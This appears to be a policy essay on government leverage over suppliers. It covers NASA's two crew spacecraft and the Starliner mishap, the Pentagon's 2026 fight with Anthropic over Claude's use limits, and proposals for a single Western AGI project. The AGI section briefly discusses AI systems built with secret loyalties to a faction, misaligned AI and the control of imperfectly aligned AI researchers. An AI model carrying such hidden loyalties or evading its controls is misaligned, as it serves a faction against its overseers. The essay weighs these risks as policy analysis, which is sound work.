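If Noetra disappoints, Japan will have few other developers to turn to. American agencies often avoid this by buying from rival suppliers. NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to fly astronauts to the International Space Station, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts with four developers. Having an alternative let NASA bring a faulty spacecraft home without its crew. Having other suppliers also made it easier for the Pentagon to punish a company that wanted to limit how the military used its AI.

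### The threat to switch

A second supplier gives a buyer leverage because the buyer can credibly take its business elsewhere. Suppose one supplier's product is worth 100 to a government, a rival's is worth 90, and each costs 60. If the better supplier is the only one, the government gains 40 by buying from it, so it will put up with delays, defects or restrictive terms that cost it up to 40. With the rival available, the government could gain 30 by switching, so it will put up with losses of only up to 10.

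If switching itself costs 15, because staff need retraining and systems need rebuilding, the limit rises from 10 to 25. Buyers can reduce the switching cost by keeping both suppliers continuously at work.

Adding rival suppliers gives a government more leverage, but how it uses that leverage depends on what it wants. It can leave a supplier that skips safety tests just as easily as one that insists on them.

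### Comparing one supplier with another

A second supplier also gives the government something to measure the other against. The economist Andrei Shleifer set out this idea, called yardstick competition, in 1985. He considered a regulator that does not know how cheaply a local monopoly could operate. If the regulator pays each firm its actual costs, no firm has a reason to save money. Shleifer's solution was to pay each of n similar firms the average cost of the others:

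price for one firm = total unit costs of the other firms / (n − 1)

A firm's own costs do not affect its price, so it keeps whatever it saves. If two firms each have costs of 100 per unit and one cuts its costs to 90, it earns 10 on every unit. Once the other firm does the same, the price falls to 90 for both. The method works even for firms that don't compete for the same customers, such as water companies in different towns.

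A ministry could apply this to AI safety by running the same tests on every developer it funds and paying more to those that fail less often than the others. It would need equally good information about all of them and would need to allow for differences between their models. The method fails if the firms agree to be equally lax, or if they all neglect a precaution that the tests do not cover, because then none looks worse than the rest.

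### The price of a second spacecraft

After the last space shuttle flight in 2011, NASA depended on Russian Soyuz capsules to carry its astronauts to the International Space Station. In September 2014 it hired Boeing and SpaceX to develop capsules and fly crews there. Boeing's contract was worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX's up to $2.6 billion. The prices were fixed, so each company had to pay for most of its own overruns.

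With hindsight, NASA could have saved most of Boeing's $4.2 billion by choosing SpaceX alone. But in 2014 Boeing was the more experienced company, and NASA might well have chosen it if it had wanted only one supplier. SpaceX would then have been the supplier left out, and adding it cost $2.6 billion. If NASA had put the chance of Boeing failing at one in four, paying that much purely as insurance would have made sense only if a failure would otherwise have cost more than $10.4 billion. The real threshold was lower, because the money also bought flights that NASA needed anyway.

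In 2019 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing 287 million dollars above the fixed prices in its contract, partly to keep the company in the programme. The payment was meant to address a scheduling problem, but NASA had not offered SpaceX the same chance to solve it. A company that knows the government wants two suppliers can expect this kind of help, which is a mild form of soft budget constraint.

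The fixed price still put most of the risk on Boeing, which has lost more than 2 billion dollars on the contract, according to New Space Economy. This protected taxpayers, but Boeing had to pay for every extra test itself.

### Starliner comes home empty

NASA had wanted both capsules, SpaceX's Crew Dragon and Boeing's Starliner, ready by 2017. Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in May 2020. NASA reported that Starliner had two software errors and lost contact with the ground during its first uncrewed test in 2019. Starliner did not carry a crew until 5 June 2024.

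On that flight, which was planned to last 8 to 14 days, five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on board. For a time it could not move forward, and it docked only after four of the thrusters recovered. Engineers from NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the two astronauts should return in it. NASA decided to bring Starliner back without them, and it landed in September (NASA, 2026). SpaceX launched its next crew with two empty seats, and Wilmore and Williams came home in that capsule in March 2025.

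During Starliner's uncrewed return, another thruster failed, this time in the crew module. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' finding that losing the one remaining backup "would have resulted in a loss of crew". Nothing further went wrong, so the astronauts would probably have survived had they been aboard. But they would have had no protection against one more failure, and NASA had not predicted that.

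Dragon made the cautious decision practical. NASA had to give up two places on a later flight and keep two people in space for about nine months, but without Dragon it would have had to use Starliner or ask Russia for seats while US-Russian relations were very bad. This is strong evidence that a second supplier can let a government act on a safety concern, because NASA used a working alternative and avoided a danger that turned out to be real.

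### Why NASA flew it at all

The investigators, who interviewed 66 people, were much more critical of what happened before and during the flight. Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed tests, and by 2019 NASA already had test results suggesting that they could overheat beyond the limits for which engineers had qualified them. NASA accepted the risk without solving the problem. The Space Review lists three root causes, none of them purely technical:

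- NASA began the programme with a "hands-off approach" and so never learned enough about the spacecraft.
- Boeing did poor systems engineering, which let the thrusters operate outside their qualified range.
- Managers in NASA's crew programme wanted two successful suppliers and accepted greater risk to get them.

The wish for a second supplier was part of the reason NASA put astronauts in an unreliable capsule. Witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. In a letter to staff summarised by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed the same wish for decisions that sometimes put the programme's survival ahead of safety. NASA found that this wish had influenced engineering decisions "especially during and immediately after the mission", when Dragon was available and the case for caution should have been easiest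 to make. Some staff felt that they had to prove Starliner unsafe, though Boeing should have had the burden of proof.

Schedule pressure made this worse. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. Each delay was short, so the staff worked as if a launch was always close. Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026). The pressure came from the fear that the programme would lose its second supplier, rather than from Boeing trying to beat SpaceX, which by then had launched eight regular crews for NASA.

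A government that insists on having two suppliers, and has only two, cannot easily threaten to drop either. NASA could refuse to use Boeing's Starliner for one trip home, but ending Boeing's contract would have broken its own policy of having two suppliers. A third company would have given NASA more freedom. Sierra Nevada had competed in 2014 with a small spaceplane, but NASA turned it down.

NASA also got less than it could have from comparing Starliner with Dragon. It had four years of results from Dragon, but the hands-off contract "limited insight into the Starliner's development", according to a passage of the investigation quoted by SpaceQ. Isaacman said bluntly that Starliner was less reliable for crew survival than other crewed vehicles, but only in February 2026, more than 18 months after the launch.

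NASA has since used its leverage more firmly. In November 2025 it cut Boeing's guaranteed missions from six to four, with options for two more, and made the first cargo-only. In February 2026 it classified the 2024 flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and said it would not put another crew on Starliner until engineers understood and corrected the technical causes. Isaacman still wants two suppliers, with good reason, since NASA depends on SpaceX while Starliner is grounded. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire Dragon, then withdrew the threat within hours.

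### Four AI suppliers and two forbidden uses

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Software is easier to replace than a spacecraft, and all four companies already had working models, so the Pentagon had better alternatives than NASA ever had.

Intelligence and defence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. The main account of the dispute is the U.S. District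 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security.

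The two threats imply opposite views of how replaceable Claude was. A government with equally good alternatives does not need to force a company to sell to it. Hegseth may have been bluffing about one of the threats, but the Pentagon's later behaviour also suggests that Claude was hard to replace. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its systems. One of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, was still negotiating on 4 March, when he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

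Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

That order went far beyond switching suppliers. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, so it could have replaced Claude without harming Anthropic. The order makes more sense as a warning to other suppliers. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers asked it what the measures meant for them. Every other company selling AI to the government could see what a refusal might cost. A government with several suppliers can do without one of them, and punishing that one warns more companies against refusing.

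### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Defence procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Sabotage or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage or other manipulation of information technology |
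| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand and that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

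The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. This time, yardstick competition helped the supplier. The Pentagon was buying similar models from Anthropic's rivals, so it could not easily present an ordinary feature of AI as a danger specific to Anthropic.

Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. It also did not affect the part of the designation based on the other law, which the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend in April. The judges described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", in a passage quoted by MeriTalk. A week after Lin's decision, Michael announced that Anthropic was still designated a risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*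 (2026).

The D.C. Circuit then upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. He added that a recent dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended in an overseas operation. He held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

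The California record makes those incidents look less serious. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor a question. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

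The majority and the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, disagreed mainly about whether a supplier must have bad intentions to count as a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade group that opposes the ruling, quotes the majority's test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Henderson thought Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

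On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

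### What the rivals accepted

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. His remark about other vendors implies that Google, OpenAI and xAI were willing to accept the clause, but he was bargaining at the time and named no company.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required that humans remain responsible for the use of force. These terms sound close to what Anthropic had asked for. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

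The disagreement is about whether a contract restricts the Pentagon more than existing law does. A clause that bans only surveillance that is already illegal adds no restriction. Amodei was concerned that AI can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data the government may lawfully collect, in ways that lawmakers did not foresee. A contract could mention surveillance and autonomous weapons and still allow what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

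The timing shows that one developer's refusal did not keep the military from getting a frontier model. OpenAI might have signed the same deal without that refusal, so the timing does not establish that the company weakened its terms to win the contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### Who should set the limits?

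The government's side starts from democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

There is also a practical worry that a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to decide whether to lift a limit on its model. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Testing beforehand may not solve this problem. Government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge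 says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

But that opacity is also a reason to listen to the developer. Anthropic said its testing showed that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. This resembles a manufacturer's operating limit, such as the temperature range of the thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule. NASA got into trouble by letting Starliner fly outside such limits. Anthropic also accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could simply choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

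Anthropic's position is stronger on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. A model's developer probably knows more than anyone else about how it fails at technical tasks such as telling a soldier from a civilian, but it has no special authority on the political question of how closely a government may watch its own citizens. A company does not need special authority to decline a sale, however, and the complaint that this gives it a private veto is weaker when the government has three other suppliers.

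Competition makes it harder for developers to maintain limits on how their models are used, though, because the Pentagon can move its business to whichever developer imposes the fewest. Developers could agree on common limits, but that might break antitrust law and would give a group of companies the same veto that the government objects to a single company having. Congress could instead write limits on surveillance into law. These would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, so no developer would lose a contract by insisting on them.

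Reliability problems need a different remedy, because lawmakers cannot judge whether a particular model is fit for a particular weapon. The Pentagon and its cloud providers now test each new Claude model before the military uses it. That puts the Pentagon in much the same position as NASA was with Starliner, when managers who badly wanted the capsule to fly were also deciding whether it was safe. An independent tester would help if it could refuse approval for a particular use and did not answer to the officials waiting for the model.

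## Proposals for a single Western AGI project

Supporters of a single Western project would put the most advanced AI development in the United States, or in a group of allied countries, under one organisation. They hope it could take more time over safety and keep its models away from China and criminals. The Pentagon could do without Claude because three other American companies sold similar models, and supporters of a single project would deliberately give up such alternatives.

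The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions differ. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, defines AGI in its *2024 Report to Congress* as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill defines it as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. A system that outperformed every expert but cost more than their salaries would meet the commission's definition but not MacAskill's.

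### What the proposals would set up

The commission's first recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also give the industry's orders a DX rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill them first. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the commission did not ask Congress to merge the companies or stop others from competing with them, so a government could carry out the whole recommendation by funding several rival developers.

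Other proposals take CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. More than 20 states jointly fund it, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AGI project could copy the shared funding, but it could hardly protect its models from theft if it published everything. Some advocates of a "CERN for AI" want a laboratory that works only on safety, which would leave existing developers in place.

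MacAskill prefers a project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would forbid anyone else to use more than 10^27 operations to train a model without the project's permission. That is about 40 times what it takes to train a 400-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens if every parameter is used for every token, so smaller developers, and perhaps the new European Future AI Lab, could keep working below the limit. MacAskill expects the limit to change as training methods improve.

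The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire and when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes. In MacAskill's summary, they would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight. The second condition matters because private companies could buy non-voting shares. If they bought all of the 23 per cent on offer, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and could reach two thirds by itself. The draft treaty that MacAskill attaches omits the second condition, and Japan or Germany would have good reason to insist on restoring it.

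Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest a more limited project in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It would carry out only safety tests and pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. Japan's chipmakers similarly shared research and competed on products. But later training can also make a model much more capable, so companies could still race at that stage. The project would therefore need to test the adapted models as well as its own.

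### What the Manhattan Project was like

The Manhattan Project had one sponsor, but it never narrowed the methods it was backing in 1942 to one. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it built plants to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and thermal diffusion. In 1945 engineers fed partly enriched uranium from one plant into another, so methods that were too slow alone worked in combination. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium as an alternative to enriched uranium, and scientists at Los Alamos designed two types of bomb. Several large companies ran the plants under contract. This precedent supports having a single sponsor pay for parallel efforts more than it supports merging AI developers into one company with one main training run.

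The Manhattan Project's history is less encouraging about racing. American leaders started the project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one, yet the work did not slow down, and the first test took place in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered. The evidence is ambiguous because the war with Japan gave the Americans another reason to continue, but a project set up to win a race may not pause when its rival drops out.

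Secrecy also failed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) also notes that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, whereas the heads of AI companies decide when to release models that other people may later misuse. Restricting who can order its use could be enough to control the bomb, but a single AGI project would also have to monitor how customers used its models.

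### Racing at home and racing with China

Merging the Western developers would remove the competition between them, which is generally a gain in the formal race models. Hadshar and Davidson agree but expect the gain to be fairly small. Teams inside one project could still race each other for chips or promotion. Without a merger, regulation could limit the worst effects of competition. Competition also has some good effects, since rival companies examine each other's models for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

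The effect on racing with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead can afford to stop and test. Pooling the West's chips might therefore slow the most dangerous part of the race by speeding up an earlier part. Suppose that separate American developers would reach human-level AI in month 36 and Chinese developers in month 42:

| | United States gets there | China gets there | Longest American pause before China catches up |
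|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American developers | Month 36 | Month 42 | 6 months |
| One American project, China unchanged | Month 30 | Month 42 | 12 months |
| Both countries centralise and gain equally | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 months |
| Both centralise, China gains more | Month 30 | Month 32 | 2 months |

If the final safety work takes nine months, only the second case leaves enough time for it. In the third, the American lead is the same, but both countries reach AGI six months earlier, so safety researchers have six months less to prepare.

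Nobody knows how much time pooling would save. If four equally equipped companies combined all their chips, the project would have four times the compute of any one of them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that training budgets grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, one company would need between 1.1 and 2 years to reach the same level alone. Pooling probably could not save much more time than this, because the companies also use their chips to serve customers and more compute does not speed up every part of research.

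Several things could offset the gain. Hadshar and Davidson expect a central project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. They also think centralising could provoke China into trying to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan to cut off its chip exports. A government that has justified the project as a way to beat China may also find it politically hard to pause for testing, even with a comfortable lead. The commission's proposal would have this problem from the start, since it asks for a programme "dedicated to racing".

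China might also copy the merger. If the United States pooled its developers, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that Washington expected AGI to be decisive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that other states would fear that a country with a national project would use its AI against them, and might respond by racing and taking shortcuts on safety. China has several leading developers today, but the Communist Party has more power to direct companies than the American government does, so it might merge them faster. Merging would do less for China, though, if its developers together still had too few advanced chips. Centralising could then widen the American lead, which Hadshar and Davidson list among the ways their judgment could be wrong.

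### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's restrictions and avoid most of the cost of training it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and argues that the government cannot let this continue. But merging the laboratories would bring any spies into the project and might give them access to more than they have now. The project would have to vet its staff again, but the government could also vet them again if the companies stayed separate.

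A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. Suppose four companies each face an independent 10 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 per cent, so a single project would be safer if its own risk were below that. If the same attackers use the same methods against all four, the risks are not independent and the combined figure is lower, which weakens the argument for merging.

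A single project would also be a more valuable target, because a thief could get the results of everyone's work at once. Hadshar and Davidson expect attacks on it to be more serious and to start earlier. They also point out that a very large project has more staff and buildings to protect, and that the government could provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. Better defences would probably stop criminals and small states, but China has the skill to overcome them and would have a stronger motive once the project existed. Centralising is therefore more likely to keep dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep them from China.

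MacAskill would also guard against theft by members, by encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding countries. One way to do this is to split the encryption key using Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 7. The project picks a line that starts at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives three countries one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7, but one country alone can't, because lines from every possible starting number pass through its point. With a more complicated curve, the project could require six of nine countries to cooperate. This protects stored weights well but does less for a running model, because the chips need the weights in usable form.

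### Who would control AGI?

Hadshar and Davidson base their conclusion on their analysis of power. A single project would hold more resources than any company does now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing or a reason to expose it. It would have less need to sell its best systems, because no rival would be selling similar ones. The rest of society could then fall far behind the project in capabilities. The project would also work more closely with the government, since a president can give more attention to one developer than to five.

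In the worst case, a small group could use AGI to take power permanently. Hadshar and Davidson worry in particular about secret loyalties, meaning hidden behaviour that makes an AI serve one person or faction. A rival laboratory with similar skills might find such behaviour, while the project's own staff might be afraid to look for it or might have put it there.

Careful design could reduce these dangers. The law could require the project to publish its risk assessments, stay out of media and politics, and let many companies sell its models. But without competitors, the project would not have to sell useful products to survive, and would do so only as long as the policy lasted. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

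They conclude that centralising is probably harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. They call this a best guess in a rough research note, and are more confident that nobody should be sure of the answer. They also think that whether a project is run well or badly makes more difference than whether there is one project or several.

Someone could accept most of Hadshar and Davidson's reasoning and still favour a merger if they thought losing control of AI was more likely. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, and a single project would cut it by a tenth, or 1 percentage point, while raising the chance of dictatorship by 4 points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the project does more harm than good. If the chance of losing control is 60 per cent, the same proportional cut is 6 points, which outweighs the added risk of dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson put the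 risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10 per cent, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. But they doubt that centralising would reduce this risk much, because China would probably speed up. A higher estimate would therefore change their conclusion only if centralising did reduce the risk.

Some people think debating a single project is pointless because rising costs will leave only one developer anyway. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law is also an obstacle to a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to become closely involved for security reasons, but it could do that through contracts and partnerships with several companies.

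### The case for one project

The best argument for a single project is that, with a monopoly, it could pause development without having to persuade rivals to pause too. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. MacAskill thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI systems do much of the research on their successors.

A late pause may be worth far more than an early one. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety and that AI systems later do the work of another 100,000 researchers. A one-month pause at that point would yield as much research as the 1,000 people would produce in more than eight years. This assumes that people can trust the results and, generously, that the work divides neatly among so many researchers. MacAskill thinks that AI researchers of roughly human ability could be useful even if they were imperfectly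 aligned, because people could control or pay them.

The project could also bring safety staff together. Researchers at each company mostly study their own employer's models, and commercial secrecy limits what they can share with researchers elsewhere. In a single project, they could all work on the most capable system without repeating tests that a rival had already done. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that making very powerful AI safe and secure may be more than private companies can manage. It also warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

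Regulators could pause AI development without merging the developers. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring every developer to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. That body could pause all the companies at once while leaving them free to check one another's work. It would have to inspect several companies instead of one and resist lobbying from all of them, and regulating such a young field is hard. But if the managers of a single project were wrong about safety, all its researchers would work under the same mistaken policy, and one who resigned in protest would have no other frontier laboratory to join.

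Neither a merger nor a regulator at home can make China wait. A pause still needs a lead or an agreement.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Both would reduce the need for a special organisation.

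### Would rivals sabotage it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before that happened, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer critics and argue that, with the right stabilising measures, such threats could deter states from bidding for dominance.

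Centralising makes sabotage more tempting because an attacker has fewer developers to stop. Suppose an attack has an even chance of stopping any one developer, and China would lose 100 units if an American developer reached AGI first. Attacking a single project reduces China's expected loss by 50, which is worthwhile if the attack and the retaliation would set China back by less than that. If any of four separate developers could reach AGI, China would have to carry out four attacks. The chance of stopping all four is about 6 per cent, so the attacks would reduce its expected loss by only about 6. China would also learn from an open merger when the threat had become serious.

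The risk of sabotage depends on more than the number of developers. China could still attack the suppliers that all four share, such as chip factories and power stations. MacAskill's project would have two protections that a purely American project would lack. It would put half its compute outside the United States, so an attacker would have to strike several countries. It would also share profits and access to AI with non-members that behaved peacefully, so they would have something to lose by attacking.

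### Does a state control its only project?

In principle, a government has more leverage over its own laboratory than over any private company, because it appoints the managers, owns the computers and can cancel the budget. During the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves could give instructions to large companies because the government owned the plants and was the only customer.

In practice the government might depend on the project more than the project depended on the government. In the earlier example of a sole supplier, the government would accept losses of up to 40 on a product that was worth 100 and cost 60. If AGI were worth 1,000 and cost the same, the government would accept losses of up to 940 before closing the project. Officials would also have trouble finding anyone else to run it, because engineers outside the project would soon lack recent experience once members had banned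 frontier training elsewhere. Under MacAskill's plan the project would own the models and could move them to another contractor, but it could not move the first contractor's staff with them. The project could avoid some of this dependence by keeping two contractors at work, much as NASA tried to keep two spacecraft.

A single national project might also strengthen the president's oversight of AI while weakening oversight by Congress and the courts. Anthropic could take its dispute with the Pentagon to court, where judges examined the government's reasons in public, but an office inside the executive branch could not. Congress could try to regain some oversight by giving itself access to test results and protecting staff who report wrongdoing, but secrecy rules would limit both.

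MacAskill proposes giving foreign governments some of the control. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, so any one of them could stop the project. He concedes that the United States might refuse. In a milder version, each country would own some of the chips and could destroy its own if the others broke the agreement. Breaking the agreement could then mean losing the other countries' chips, but the country with half the chips could still carry on.

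### What the US government did in 2026

Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The Genesis Mission, which his department now leads, is organised quite differently from the Manhattan Project. It began in November 2025 and aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

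By October 2026 it had selected 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the 12 latest large awards, which total 159 million dollars. Universities, national laboratories and a fusion company will lead work on subjects such as enzymes, particle accelerators and geothermal energy, and none of these teams is trying to build AGI. The average award is about 13 million dollars, slightly less than the cost of the computing for the Korean startup Motif's latest model.

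Companies provide much of the mission's support. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that eleven partners have promised the mission's consortium 2.4 billion dollars in AI tools and computing credits, including 1 billion from Nvidia, 500 million from AMD and 200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google are also contributing. The consortium brings rival developers together as suppliers to scientists, but they keep their own models and customers. The government is also building a national AI platform for science, which a later administration could develop into a more centralized project, but the mission is currently a portfolio of separate developers.

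The Super Intelligence Force is less of a single project than its name suggests. President Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", announced it on 4 October with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. Its members include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The task force concentrates decisions about AI in the White House but leaves development with the companies.

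A few days earlier, the leading developers had signed the White House accord on safety controls and audits. Each company is to hire its own independent auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes it as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation, which is close to the opposite of a state project.

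People outside the government are still arguing for and against a takeover. In June, Adam Thierer complained in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that every major technological revolution brings demands for central management or public ownership. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, which compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not stay in the hands of oligarchs. But a government could buy all the leading laboratories and keep them as rivals instead of merging them, as the United States has long done with Los Alamos and Livermore, the two national laboratories that design its nuclear weapons and review each other's work.
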